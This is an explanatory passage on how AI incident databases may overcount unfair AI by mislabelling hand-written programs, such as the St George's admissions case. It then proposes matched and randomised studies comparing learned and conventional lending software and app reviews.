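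New laws may make the imbalance worse. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to the authorities, though it does not require the authorities to publish the reports. The Act does not require a bank to report incidents involving a hand-written scorecard.

### When a written program counts as AI

The St George's case shows how loosely these databases can use the term "AI". According to the AI Incident Database, Geoffrey Franglen "developed an AI system", but he wrote the medical school's program by hand. An automatic classification in the same entry lists AI as the main cause of the harm, although the program copied human assessors' preferences. The entry is also dated 1998, apparently a misprint for 1988, so a chart of incidents by year would show the case a decade late.

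The editors have followed their own rules. Atherton and McGregor define AI by abilities that people associate with human intelligence, such as classification and prediction, and do not require a system to learn from data. According to the AI Incident Database, no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence, so its criteria change over time. These broad, changing criteria are reasonable for an archive meant to help people avoid repeating mistakes, but they become a problem when someone counts the entries as evidence that machine learning is unfair.

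A mislabelled case distorts a comparison twice, because it adds to one count and subtracts from the other. If investigators knew of six unfair AI-based systems and six unfair conventional ones, but labelled two of the conventional ones as AI, they would count eight AI-based systems and four conventional ones. AI-based software would then appear twice as likely to be unfair.

The Dutch benefits affair is harder to classify, since a learned model, a written repayment rule and officials' decisions all did harm. The AI Incident Database lists it under a title that attributes the harm to a "discriminatory algorithm". Paeth and colleagues, who help run the database, use the affair to illustrate a different problem, whether to count it as one incident or as one for each family.

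Stricter definitions reduce the totals. Researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed some of the entries in the AI Incident Database and applied a definition that required a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 43 of the reviewed incidents involved different treatment by race, and 37 of these met the stricter definition. For sex, the figures were 21 and 18. About one in seven incidents in each group did not meet the definition, though not necessarily because the software was conventional.

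### A matched study

A study that could test the claim would start from a list of systems in use, not a list of complaints. For example, a financial regulator could require every lender it supervises to name the software that decides on small loans. Researchers would sort the programs into written, learned and mixed, based on where their rules came from. They would do this before finding out how the programs treated different groups, so that a bad result could not influence the label.

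Next, researchers would pair each AI-based program with a conventional one that does the same job for similar applicants at a lender of similar size. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a form of question that works well here because it specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to that risk, which harm to count and over what period. For example, researchers could ask how many group B applicants who would have repaid were refused by the lender's software in a year. They would ask this about both kinds of program and also compare impact ratios, calibration and paired-test results.

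The study would have to be large. If 10% of conventional programs and 20% of AI-based ones failed a given test, researchers would need about 200 programs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to test each program on several hundred applicants from each group, or many of the results would be due to chance.

Even after matching, lenders that adopt AI may differ from the others in unrecorded ways, such as having better data or more ambitious managers. A trial inside one lender would avoid this problem. The lender could randomly assign applications to a written scorecard, a logistic regression or a more flexible model, all built to predict the same outcome from the same information. Comparing the first two would show the effect of learning from data, and comparing the last two would show the effect of flexibility. The lender would also have to approve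 a small random sample of the applicants each program refused, to see whether they repaid.

The argument from opacity needs a separate test. Researchers could build the same unfair condition into a hand-coded program and one trained on data, give each to different teams of auditors, and measure how long the teams took to find it. They could repeat the test with and without giving the auditors access to the training data and the code.

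App reviews would be easier to study because they are already public. Researchers could collect reviews of apps without AI and match those apps to AI-based apps by category, which matters because the complaint rate for communication apps was 11 times that for business apps. They would have to check the classifier again on the new reviews, since it was trained only on reviews of AI-based apps, and count complaints about missing features or prices separately from complaints about automated decisions. They could also follow the same apps before and after their owners added an AI component, using apps that never added one as a control.
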